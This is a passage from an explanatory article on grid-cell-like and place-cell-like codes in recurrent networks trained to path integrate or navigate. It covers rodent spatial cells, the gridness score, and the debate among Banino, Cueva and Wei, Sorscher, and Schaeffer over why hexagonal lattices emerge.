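# Map-like and grid-cell-like spatial codes in trained navigation agents

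## Spatial cells in the brain and the networks compared with them

Map-like and grid-cell-like spatial codes are patterns of activity that arise in some artificial neural networks trained to track their own position or travel to a goal. The names come from neuroscience. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded neurons in the brains of rats that fire according to where the animal is or which way it faces, and many regard these neurons as parts of an internal map. Some trained networks contain units that behave in much the same way. In others, no single unit clearly does, but a separate model can reconstruct part of a building's floor plan from the network's memory. It is harder to establish whether a network uses any of this spatial information to choose its next move.

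### Cells that fire by place, direction and distance to a wall

A place cell is a neuron active mainly when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported the first place cells in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. They recorded from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is also important for memory, using fine electrodes in 23 rats. Each rat walked, ate, groomed or slept on a small platform with a curtain around three sides. Of the 76 units they recorded, 21 followed the rat's movements and 14 its arousal or attention. Only eight fired solely or most strongly when the rat was on a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. The clearest of these fired only while the experimenter's hand restrained the rat in the right position, and it stopped when the lights went out. Based on these eight cells,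 they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial reference map. The evidence was thin, and they described it as preliminary in the paper's subtitle.

Later recordings made the case much stronger. Typically, a rat wanders around a box for about ten minutes while experimenters track it and mark a dot on its path each time a neuron fires. A place cell's dots cluster in one patch, called its place field. Averaging the activity at each location gives a rate map, a picture of the floor coloured by how strongly the cell fires, and researchers draw the same picture for units in artificial networks. According to Jeffery's (2024) review, *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, place fields in these experiments stay in the same spot over repeated visits and whichever way the animal faces, and they persist when landmarks are removed. If the rat moves to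 a new environment, however, some cells fall silent, others start firing, and others fire in new spots, a change known as remapping. One neuron therefore takes part in many maps, and the joint activity of many cells identifies a location.

Each head direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it stands. James Ranck discovered these cells, and Taube and colleagues later described them in full, as *The Art of Grid Fields* recounts. The cells' preferred directions are set relative to local landmarks. When experimenters rotate a card on the wall of a familiar, otherwise symmetrical enclosure, the rat's head direction cells shift their preferred directions to follow the card. They nearly always shift together, keeping the same angles between their preferred directions.

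The group of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Norway reported the discovery of grid cells in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). The medial entorhinal cortex is one of the main inputs to the hippocampus. A grid cell there fires at many places, which form the corners of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor, so each firing field has six equally distant neighbours. Researchers measure how hexagonal a rate map is with a gridness score, which rises the more closely the map repeats under a 60-degree rotation. The distance between neighbouring fields is the cell's scale. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* how a rodent's grid cells form a handful of groups, or modules, with distinct scales rather than varying smoothly in scale from cell to cell. Each module has its own lattice, which its cells share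 but shift sideways by different amounts. Other cells nearby combine a lattice with a preferred heading. The Nobel Assembly (2014) gave half of that year's prize in medicine to O'Keefe and the other half to the Mosers for this work.

Theorists predicted the last type before anyone recorded it. O'Keefe and Burgess had put rats in a box with movable walls and found that place fields shifted or stretched when the walls moved, with different cells following different walls. To explain this, they and their colleagues proposed cells that respond to a wall at a set distance and direction from the animal. Researchers later recorded such cells in two brain regions. Those in the medial entorhinal cortex fire when the rat is right up against a wall and are usually called border cells. Their directional tuning is allocentric, meaning relative to the surroundings, so a cell tuned to a wall in the north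 fires whichever way the rat is facing. Other neurons respond to walls egocentrically, meaning relative to the animal's own body, such as a wall on its left.

### Path integration

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of where it is by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. If it has gone two metres north and then one metre east, it can work out the direct way home without seeing any landmarks.

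Dorrell and Whittington state the requirement mathematically. If *g*(*x*) is the pattern of neural activity that represents position *x*, then after a step Δ*x* the brain has to turn *g*(*x*) into *g*(*x* + Δ*x*). Place cells make this easy because the active cell and the step together determine which cell should fire next, but the brain then needs a separate cell for every location. If each cell instead fires at several scattered places, combinations of cells can represent far more locations, but the brain would have to learn separately what each combination becomes after a step north. Grid cells avoid this problem because all the cells in a module fire in shifted copies of one lattice, so the active cell and the step determine the next cell no matter which of the active cell's fields the animal is in. One module's activity is the same at a location and at its repeats across the floor, so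 having several modules with different scales helps.

In path integration, small errors in measuring each step accumulate, so the estimate of position drifts. Contact with a wall can correct this drift in grid cells. Jeffery describes a compromise between path integration and information from the walls: when experimenters stretched a box, place fields and grid fields both moved only about half as far as the wall.

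Researchers still disagree somewhat about how closely grid cells and path integration are linked. Dorrell and Whittington consider the link well established. They note that damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, and that removing one type of receptor from a region that includes that area disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and made animals worse at tasks that depend on path integration. Jeffery accepts that path integration produces the regular spacing of grid-cell firing, but thinks it is spread more widely through the brain.

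### The cognitive map

The idea of a map in the head predates these recordings. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman argued against the behaviourist view that animals learn only links between a stimulus and a response. His best-known evidence is a shortcut experiment he published with Ritchie and Kalish in 1946, though it is often dated to his 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*.

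*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the details of Tolman's experiment. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a central platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a reward. Tolman's team then blocked the runway and opened a fan of 18 new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the reward had been. Of the 53 rats included in the results, 19 took that path and nine took the next most popular one. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the location of the food and not just a sequence of turns.

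Most experiments of this kind have not reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 in 13 published studies, including the original, and found that subjects preferred the shortcut at above-chance rates in only 17% of them. More often (32%), subjects took a path right next to the blocked one. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the reward, so the rats may have headed for the lamp. That does not fully explain the difference, since few of the later experiments found that subjects went by the light, and no other single flaw explains it. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation on its own, which leaves open whether rats have maps. What Tolman meant is also disputed. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that interpreting Tolman through later psychology badly distorts the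 1948 text.

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel gave the idea a stricter form in a 1978 book, *The hippocampus as a cognitive map*. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) define a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. The framework stays still while the animal moves through it. They illustrate this with two billiard balls. As a person walks around the table, the red ball appears to move from the left of the blue ball to its right, but neither ball has moved on the table.

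They also describe how an animal could get around without a map. It could approach or avoid a cue, or make a fixed movement when it meets one, such as turning right at a corner. Their examples of the first strategy include "Go to the light", which is what critics suspect Tolman's rats of doing. An animal with a map can also head for a place it cannot perceive and get there by any open route.

Many authors now use the word "map" more loosely. Jeffery uses it for a correspondence between neural activity and the world that supports inferences, such as which path is shortest. She argues that the brain holds a mosaic of fragments, some more metrically accurate than others, rather than one unified map. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any spatial representation that enables intelligent navigation, such as taking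 shortcuts. A claim that a network has a "map" can therefore mean much less than it would in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense.

### Recurrent networks and three ways to train them

A navigation agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, step after step. If its network computed each action from the current observation alone, the agent would have no record of where it had been. A recurrent network solves this by carrying a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. The most common design in these experiments is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Wijmans and colleagues write its update as

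(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = LSTM(*o*ₜ, (*h*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ₋₁))

where *o*ₜ is the current observation and the pair (*h*, *c*) is the memory. The part written *c* is a longer-lasting store. Learned gates control how much of it the network keeps at each step, how much new information it adds, and how much it passes on to *h*, which feeds the rest of the agent. "Hidden state" here covers both parts. In the agents of Wijmans and colleagues it comes to 3,072 numbers.

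Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. The weights then stay fixed and hold whatever the agent has learned about navigation in general. The hidden state is separate from the weights and starts empty on each journey. If the agent has never been in a building before, any information it has about the position of a particular wall must be in the hidden state.

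The spatial codes researchers find in a network depend heavily on how they trained it. In supervised training, they give the network the correct output for each moment, called the target, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. A network that tracks its position might receive speed and turning as input, with its true coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells as the target. Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to localise itself from mainly velocity signals and found grid-like units, whose firing fields form a lattice like that of a grid cell. The training required the network to represent position, so the surprising result is the hexagonal pattern. Researchers have since argued at length over how far this pattern depends on the choice of target, a dispute that Dorrell and Whittington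 review.

Networks can also learn without being given coordinates, by predicting their next observation, such as the next camera image. Information about position makes this prediction easier, so networks may learn to represent position as a by-product.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers to copy. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Wijmans and colleagues used this method to train agents without vision in simulated replicas of real houses, rewarding them for getting closer to a goal and for reaching it. The reward did not depend on building a map. The agents received their position and heading relative to the starting point at every step, so recovering an agent's position from its memory would show very little. Recovering the layout of the walls would show more, because the agent could discover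 it only by moving around and bumping into things.

Banino and colleagues combined these methods by building their position-tracking network into a larger agent and then training that agent by reinforcement learning to reach goals. The agent's grid-like units therefore do not show that reward alone would have produced a grid code.

### Correlation, decoding and use

Research on spatial codes often conflates three claims: that a unit's activity correlates with place, that position or layout can be decoded from the hidden state, and that the agent uses this information to choose its actions. Each claim must be tested separately, with its own kind of evidence.

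A rate map shows a correlation between a unit's activity and the agent's location, which can arise for several reasons. If an agent always turns left in the same corner, for example, a unit that responds to left turns will appear to have a place field there. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had to separate their eight spatial units from a larger number whose activity depended on what the rat was doing, and anyone who records from an artificial agent has the same problem.

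To find out what information a network holds, researchers freeze it and train a separate model, the decoder, to predict some quantity from the hidden state. They then test the decoder on data it has not seen. Wijmans and colleagues did this for collisions, although their agents had no collision sensor. A simple linear decoder predicted from the hidden state whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It still reached 96% using only ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers, so the information was easy to read out. Decoding can succeed even if no single unit has a tidy rate map, because the information may be spread over many units. But a successful decoder does not prove that the agent's policy, the part that turns inputs and memory into a choice of action, uses the same information. A very flexible decoder may also construct a layout that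 the network itself never represented.

To show that an agent uses a spatial code, an experimenter has to change the code and observe how the agent's behaviour changes. When Banino and colleagues silenced grid-like units in their agent, it navigated less well and represented the distance and direction to the goal less accurately. They took this as support for the theory that a grid code lets an animal or an agent work out the straight line to a remembered goal. A drop in performance is some evidence that the agent uses the code, but many kinds of damage will make an agent perform worse. A more convincing test is to alter the position or layout that the agent's memory represents, predict where the agent should go if it relies on that information, and see whether it goes there.

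## Grid-like units in networks trained to track their position

In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in recurrent networks that had learned to track their own position. In both cases a program, not the network, generated the paths. One group, at DeepMind and University College London, then built its network into an agent that travels to goals, and reported both stages in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018).

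### How the network learned to path integrate

Banino and colleagues simulated a rat foraging in a square arena 2.2 m wide, in runs of 15 seconds. The rat's speed and turning varied at random, and it slowed and turned when within 3 cm of a wall, so its paths covered the floor evenly. At each time step the network received only the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning velocity.

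These inputs went into an LSTM with 128 units. At the start of each run, the LSTM's memory was computed from the rat's true position and heading, so the network had to keep track of a known position, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

The LSTM's output passed to a layer of 512 linear units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The grid-like units appeared in this layer. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the 512 units at every time step, and the network had to produce its output from the other half.

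The training target was the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head direction cells. The researchers scattered the centres of the place fields over the arena at random before training and then left them in place. When the rat was at position *x*, the target for place cell *i*, with its centre at *μ*ᵢ, was

*c*ᵢ = exp(−‖*x* − *μ*ᵢ‖² / 2*σ*²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*x* − *μ*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²)

The numerator is a bell-shaped bump around the cell's centre, and *σ* sets its width. Dividing by the sum over all the cells makes the activities add up to 1. Banino and colleagues list *σ* as 1 cm, while 256 centres in an arena of this size lie roughly 14 cm apart, so at most positions nearly all the target activity falls on the closest cell. The head direction targets use a similar formula for angles.

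Training adjusted the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the targets and the network's predictions:

*L* = −Σᵢ *c*ᵢ log *y*ᵢ − Σⱼ *h*ⱼ log *z*ⱼ

Here *y* and *z* are the predicted activities of the place cells and head direction cells, and *h* is the head direction target. After 300,000 updates, the position decoded from the network's output was off by an average of 16 cm at the end of a 15-second run, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

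Banino and colleagues trained their network on place cells to study grid cells, although in the brain grid cells send signals to the hippocampus, where the place cells are. They point out that the two kinds of cell lie close together and that place and head direction cells appear in rat pups before mature grid cells do. Each target cell has at most one field, and the field centres are at random positions, so the researchers did not build a lattice into the target.

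### The gridness score

To count grid-like units, the researchers needed a rule for what qualifies. They used the gridness score, which neuroscientists had developed for recordings from animals. Banino and colleagues calculated it for each unit as follows:

1. Make the unit's rate map, dividing the arena into 32 × 32 squares.
2. Slide a copy of the rate map across the original and, for every shift, calculate the correlation between the overlapping parts. The resulting picture is the spatial autocorrelogram. It has a peak in the middle, where the copy lies exactly on top of the original. If the unit's fields form a hexagonal lattice, six more peaks surround the middle one, because a shift of one lattice spacing in any of six directions brings the fields back into line.
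3. Cut out a ring around the central peak, leaving out the peak itself.
4. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated ring with the unrotated one.
5. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, and subtract the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees.
6. Repeat with wider and wider rings, and keep the highest result.

If *r*₆₀ is the correlation after a rotation of 60 degrees, and so on, the score for one ring is

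gridness = min(*r*₆₀, *r*₁₂₀) − max(*r*₃₀, *r*₉₀, *r*₁₅₀)

Suppose a unit's ring has correlations of 0.7 at 60 degrees and 0.8 at 120 degrees, and of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. The lower of the first two is 0.7 and the highest of the other three is −0.2, so the score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square lattice gets a negative score because its ring matches itself after a 90-degree turn, and that high correlation is subtracted.

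Using the lowest and highest correlations makes the score strict, since a single poor match at 60 or 120 degrees is enough to lower it. Keeping the best of several rings makes it more lenient, because a rate map with a few irregular blobs can score fairly high on one ring by chance. A score therefore means little unless we know how high irregular maps tend to score.

Banino and colleagues estimated this by shuffling. For each unit, they divided the rate map into its separate firing fields, moved the peak of each field to a random position, and rebuilt the field around its peak as closely as they could. The shuffled map has much the same blobs as the original but no regular arrangement. They did this 100 times for each of the units and scored every shuffled map, which gave a null distribution: the range of scores to expect from a patchy unit with no lattice. The threshold for a unit was the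 95th percentile of its distribution. Averaged over units, this came to 0.37, and they counted any unit above 0.37 as grid-like. The example unit, at 0.9, would pass easily. (A reporting checklist attached to the paper gives the 99th percentile instead, which conflicts with the methods.)

They also tried a second null distribution, made from the units of 500 untrained networks. It gave a lower threshold, so they kept the stricter one from the shuffled maps. The shuffle is also more informative because it tests whether a unit's fields are regularly arranged, not just whether the unit has fields.

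### Grid-like units in the linear layer

Of the 512 linear units, 129 (25.2%) passed the threshold. If every unit had been patchy and irregular, about 5% (roughly 26) would have passed by chance, so some of the 129 may be false positives, but most are not.

The units' scales ranged from 28 to 115 cm and fell into clusters, as they do in rodents. Banino and colleagues fitted the distribution with one to eight bell curves, penalising fits that used more curves. Three curves fitted best, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each scale is about 1.5 times the one below it, a ratio within the range reported for rodents. To test whether the clustering arose by chance, they added a random amount to every unit's scale. In 500 repetitions, the altered scales were never as clustered as the real ones.

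Other units resembled different cell types from the same part of the brain. About 10% responded to heading and about 9% to the edges of the arena, and a small number had place fields. Fourteen of the grid-like units also preferred a particular heading, as some grid cells in the brain do. The grid-like units' rate maps two-thirds of the way through training closely matched those at the end.

To check that the result was not a fluke, the researchers retrained the network 100 times with different random starting weights and place cell centres. Grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23% of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. They also appeared in a circular arena, where 21.9% of units counted as grid-like and their scales formed two clusters instead of three. These repetitions show that the result is reliable for one set of training settings. Other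 researchers later investigated how it changes with different settings.

When Banino and colleagues trained the network without dropout, none of the 512 rate maps had the regular, repeating structure of a grid cell, so learning to path integrate was not enough to produce that structure. They conclude that regularisation, meaning any training constraint that discourages a network from relying on fragile or extreme solutions, was critical, and they compare dropout to the noise in real neural systems.

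### A second network with coordinates as its target

The other 2018 study reached a similar result with a simpler network and a different target. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 100 recurrently connected units without the gates of an LSTM. The activity of each unit followed the equation

*τ* d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ + (input to unit *i*) + *b*ᵢ + *ξ*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ = tanh(*x*ᵢ)

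A unit's activation *x*ᵢ decays towards zero unless other units or the external input keep it up. *W* holds the strengths of the connections between units, *b*ᵢ is a learned constant, and *ξ*ᵢ is random noise. The external inputs at every step were the simulated animal's speed and direction of movement. Banino's network received turning velocity rather than direction, so it had to compute the heading.

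The network had to produce the animal's *x* and *y* coordinates as weighted sums of its units' activity. There were no simulated place cells. Coordinates change smoothly across the arena, so the target had no fields that units could have copied or combined to form the lattice.

Cueva and Wei also had to constrain training before grid-like units appeared. They added the noise *ξ* to every unit and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (for example, 90%), so that the network had to hold its position in memory while noise disturbed it. They also penalised the units' average squared activity, as a stand-in for neurons' energy use. They found no grid-like units when they left out either the noise or the penalty. Both 2018 studies therefore needed some disturbance during training, though they introduced it differently. Cueva and Wei add that Kanitscheider and Fiete trained an LSTM on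 navigation tasks in 2016 but reported no grid-like patterns.

Cueva and Wei trained networks in square, triangular and hexagonal arenas and found that the lattices formed by their grid-like units depended on the arena's shape. Square arenas tended to produce rectangular lattices, and the other two produced lattices closer to the triangular pattern that a rat's grid cells keep even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggest that the difference from rats may come from experience, since laboratory rats have probably explored spaces of several shapes and each network was trained in only one. They propose raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether square lattices appear.

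The firing patterns of their grid-like units also repeated only a few times across the arena and did not vary in scale, while the scales of recorded grid cells increase by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. They sorted units into types by examining the rate maps, and many of their grid-like units in the square arena would probably fail the gridness test that Banino and colleagues used, because that test gives rectangular lattices low scores. In both studies, a regular, repeating code emerged from position tracking, but only Banino's network produced a clearly hexagonal one in a square arena.

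Cueva and Wei's network also developed border units, units with band-shaped fields, and many units with stable but irregular fields. Early in training, all the units resembled border units. Some kept this pattern to the end, and others changed a great deal before they became grid-like. In rats, border cells also come first. They are present about two weeks after birth, and grid cells mature at about four weeks. Cueva and Wei suggest that a border response may be easier to wire up. The parallel is loose, since they accept that their training method is biologically implausible.

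The border units may help the network correct its position estimate. Cueva and Wei trained the network on runs of 500 steps, but its error stayed stable on runs at least 10,000 times longer, even though noise should have made the estimate drift. The error did grow while the simulated animal was away from the walls, then fell when it reached one, as drift does in real grid cells. The network received no direct signal of a wall, but the simulation kept the animal inside the arena, so the directions the network received near a wall differed from those in the open. This difference was enough for the network to correct its estimate.

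### Supervision, not reward

In both studies, the grid-like units came from supervised training on position. No network received a reward for reaching a goal, so the results do not show that an agent would develop a grid code because it needed one to get there.

Banino and colleagues also kept training the position-tracking network inside their navigating agent on simulated place and head direction cells, using experience the agent had collected. The reward-trained part of the agent sent no training signal back to this network, so reward could influence its units only indirectly, by changing where the agent went and therefore what experience it collected. In this version, which also received occasional visual information, 21.4% of the linear units were grid-like.

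### A shared map for several agents

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents grid-like units as the product of prediction alone. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain learns by predicting what comes next and correcting its errors. Fang, Guo and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to find a hidden target in a maze. Each agent saw the maze through its own camera, built an overhead map of it, and sent its teammates short messages about what it had found. A separate network tracked the agent's position from its velocity.

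Fang and colleagues trained this network to match the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 32 simulated head direction cells, which they calculated from the agent's true position and heading. Their methods therefore do not support their statement that its grid-like units developed "without any explicit spatial supervision". The training and the architecture, a 128-unit LSTM followed by a linear layer with 50% dropout, are very close to those Banino and colleagues used in 2018. The result is better evidence that the 2018 method works again, in a larger arena of 15 m by 15 m, than it is evidence that prediction can replace a position target.

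The highest gridness score they show is 0.96, in a unit that began training without a clear lattice. This score can't be compared with Banino's threshold of 0.37 because they calculated it differently. They subtracted the average correlation at 30, 90 and 150 degrees from the average at 60 and 120 degrees, while Banino and colleagues subtracted the highest correlation in the first group from the lowest in the second. For the same ring, the score from averages is always at least as high as the score from Banino's stricter rule. The unit in the example above, which scored 0.9, would score 0.75 − (−0.3) = 1.05 using averages.

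Gridness rose during training while the error in tracking position fell, and Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses the lattice to solve the task. But many things change as a network trains, so this correlation does not show that one change caused the other. They also decided when to stop training partly by gridness, continuing until the scores levelled off. In another test, they disabled what they call the grid-cell scaffold, and the agents tracked their paths less accurately and built more distorted maps. This shows that the maps benefit from a good estimate of position, but not that the estimate has to come from units with hexagonal fields.

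The study's newer finding is that some units respond to another agent's location. Researchers have recorded similar cells, called social place cells, in the hippocampus of bats. Fang and colleagues extended the position-tracking network to receive the velocities of both the agent and a partner, and trained it to predict both agents' place and head direction cell activity and the distance between them. They then recorded the units while only the agent moved, only the partner moved, both moved, and neither moved.

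Some units had a place field for the agent's own position and hardly responded to the partner. Others did the reverse, and a third group responded to both. Other units preferred a short, medium or long distance between the agents. As with the grid-like units, the training target explains much of this, because the network had to output the partner's position and the distance. Fang and colleagues also made the appearance of distinct partner-tuned units one of their criteria for successful training, so it is hard to say that these units emerged spontaneously.

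They also silenced 20 units that were selective for distance, which made the network's distance predictions worse than silencing 20 units chosen at random. This is good evidence that the network uses those units to estimate distance. It is weaker evidence about how the agents move. The distance estimate feeds into a reward for keeping apart from teammates while exploring, so it can influence where an agent learns to go. But the learned policy only picks which of 16 regions of the map to explore next, and a conventional search algorithm, A*, then plans the route.

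## Why hexagonal codes appear, and when they do not

The two 2018 studies did not explain why a network that tracks its position should develop a lattice at all, or why Banino's lattices were roughly hexagonal in a square arena while Cueva and Wei's were rectangular. A year later, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. They attributed the lattice to the shape of the place fields in the training target and to a constraint that prevents negative activity in the network's units, with movement playing almost no role.

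### From place fields to a hexagonal lattice

Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network in a simulated box 2.2 m wide: a plain recurrent network that received velocity, a copy of Banino's LSTM with its dropout, and a single layer of units that received the place-cell activity directly, with no velocity input and no memory. Changing the shape of the place fields changed the learned patterns in the same way in all three. The researchers therefore analysed a problem that all three networks must solve, finding unit activities whose weighted sums reproduce the place-cell activity.

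Let *P* be a table of place-cell activity, with a row for each location in the box and a column for each cell. Let *G* be the same kind of table for the network's units, so that each column of *G* is one unit's rate map, and let *W* hold the weights from the units to the output. The network's approximation of the place cells is *GW*, and its error is

*E* = ‖*P* − *GW*‖²

which is the squared difference summed over all locations and cells. For any set of rate maps, ordinary regression gives the best weights. Sorscher and colleagues substituted these weights and considered rate maps that all have the same overall strength and are orthogonal to one another. The error then becomes

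*E* = constant − Tr(*G*ᵀ*ΣG*), where *Σ* = *PP*ᵀ

so the network does best by making the last term as large as possible. *Σ* has an entry for every pair of locations, and the entry is high when the same place cells are active at both. For a single unit with rate map *g*, the term is *g*ᵀ*Σg*. It grows when the unit is similarly active at locations with similar place-cell activity.

If the place fields cover the box evenly, the entries of *Σ* depend only on how far apart two locations are. The eigenvectors of such a matrix, meaning the patterns it rescales without changing their form, are approximately plane waves: parallel stripes of high and low activity. Gradient learning for a single unit follows

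d*g*/d*t* = −*λg* + *Σg*

where *λ* limits the unit's overall strength. Each wave grows at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue, and the fastest-growing waves crowd out the rest. A wave's eigenvalue is high if the place fields strongly contain its wavelength. Because the fields are round, the direction of the stripes makes no difference. The winners are therefore all the waves of one wavelength, running in every direction, and on a plot of frequency against direction they form a ring.

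The shape of the place fields determines which wavelength wins. A Gaussian field is a plain bump, and it contains long waves most strongly. The longest waves that fit into a square box run parallel to its walls, at right angles to each other, and adding them gives a square lattice. A centre-surround field has a ring of inhibition around the bump. The usual formula for it is a difference of Gaussians:

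*p*(*x*) = *α*_E exp(−‖*x* − *μ*‖² / 2*σ*_E²) − *α*_I exp(−‖*x* − *μ*‖² / 2*σ*_I²)

Here *μ* is the centre of the field, *α*_E and *α*_I are the heights of the two bumps, and *σ*_I is larger than *σ*_E, so the negative bump is wider than the positive one. Locations a short distance apart have similar place-cell activity, but locations somewhat farther apart have opposite activity. Stripes of an intermediate wavelength fit this pattern best. Stripes of that wavelength can run in many directions, and nothing favours one direction over another, so a unit ends up with an irregular mixture of them.

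The ban on negative activity removes this freedom. Sorscher and colleagues added a penalty for negative values and approximated it by a power series in *g*. Only the cubic term affects the form of the pattern. It acts on three waves at a time, and only when their wavevectors add up to zero. (A wavevector is an arrow at right angles to the stripes, and it is longer for shorter wavelengths.) Three arrows of equal length can add up to zero only by forming an equilateral triangle, so the three sets of stripes cross at 60 degrees. The best rate map is

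*g*(*x*) ∝ cos(*k*₁·*x* + *φ*₁) + cos(*k*₂·*x* + *φ*₂) + cos(*k*₃·*x* + *φ*₃)

with *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ = 0 and *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + *φ*₃ = 0. The crests of the three waves then meet at the points of a hexagonal lattice. The sum reaches 3 at those points and never falls below −1.5. Two waves at right angles, which make a square lattice, swing between 2 and −2, so a square pattern loses more when units cannot go negative.

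Researchers often impose the ban on negative values with the ReLU activation function, which replaces every negative value with zero. Sorscher and colleagues show that many other functions would also work, as long as they treat positive and negative values differently, which the tanh function that Cueva and Wei used does not.

The simulations agreed with the theory. All three networks developed square lattices with broad Gaussian place fields. With centre-surround fields they developed irregular patterns that only occasionally looked hexagonal, but when the researchers also required non-negative activity, all three developed regular hexagonal lattices. The very narrow fields that Banino and colleagues used in 2018 also gave irregular patterns, which weakens their result. Dorrell and Whittington report a concern from Sorscher's group that Banino's units are no more grid-like than low-pass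 filtered noise, which is random noise smoothed until only broad blobs remain. This noise is a harder comparison to beat than Banino's shuffling test, because its blobs tend to keep some distance from one another, whereas the test moved fields to random positions.

The learning equation also resembles one that neuroscientists already used in continuous attractor models of grid cells. In these models, theorists set the connections in a sheet of neurons by hand so that each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those a little farther away. Activity on the sheet then settles into a periodic pattern of bumps. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a version of their learning equation has the same resting points as these models, with *Σ* in place of the hand-set connections. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a recurrent network learns to hold the pattern steady and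 shift it as the animal moves.

It also does not explain the brain's sequence of scales. When many units share the task, some have to use less favoured wavelengths, so hexagonal maps appear at several scales. With Gaussian targets, several of these scales differed by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), close to the ratio in rodents. Sorscher and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the ratio comes from the limited set of waves that fit into a square box, which they chose for convenience.

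### More than 11,000 networks

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, all in a box of the same size, to see how often grid-like units appear. They varied the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), dropout, the penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the training target. They could not try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier papers, which should have made grid-like units more common in their sample.

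A network counted as a good path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and most networks passed. The test for grid-like units was lenient, since a single unit with a gridness score above 0.8 was enough for a network to count as possibly having them. In an online summary of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues put the share at under 10% of the networks that tracked position accurately. That percentage depends on which settings went into the sweep, so it can't be read as the chance that a typical network would develop a grid code. The results for each target are more informative:

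| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, Cartesian or polar | None |
| Gaussian place fields | No more than in filtered noise |
| Difference of Gaussians, bumps of equal height | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, heights in the range the theory favours | Rare |
| Difference of softmaxes, one field of a set width per cell | Yes, at certain widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, several fields of mixed widths per cell | None |

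A softmax rescales activities so that they add up to 1 across the population. A difference-of-softmaxes target applies this to the narrow bumps and the wide bumps separately before subtracting, which keeps the balance between them fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, while their code used a difference of softmaxes. With equal heights, a surround twice as wide as the centre covers four times the area, so inhibition far outweighs excitation. The strongest component of the target is then a constant level of activity, which has no wavelength.

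They also tested the theory's prediction for other ratios of the two heights. As predicted, no lattice appeared at ratios where the theory rules one out, but most networks scored no better than filtered noise even at ratios where it allows one. In a dense sweep of 1,086 runs, only one did better than networks trained on the softmax target, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did poorly.

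When grid-like units did appear, the width of the target fields set their scale, with wider fields producing a wider lattice. Almost every network had just one module. Banino and colleagues had said the ratio between their units' scales matched that in rodents, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a scale the programmer chose cannot count as a prediction about the brain. The width also had to be precise. In Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, 12 cm worked well but 11 or 13 cm did not.

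The last row of the table is the most relevant to biology, because real place cells have fields of different sizes and many have several fields. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that produced grid-like units most readily and gave the target cells several fields each, on average, with widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks tracked position just as accurately, but the grid-like units disappeared.

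Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that coordinates never produced a grid code may be compatible with Cueva and Wei's results, even though Cueva and Wei used coordinates as their target and did get lattices. Cueva and Wei relied on noise and an activity penalty, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not vary. Cueva and Wei's lattices were also mostly rectangular, so they would have had low gridness scores anyway.

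### The reply and the rejoinder

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) responded that the sweeps were entirely consistent with their theory, since hexagonal grid cells appear robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise.

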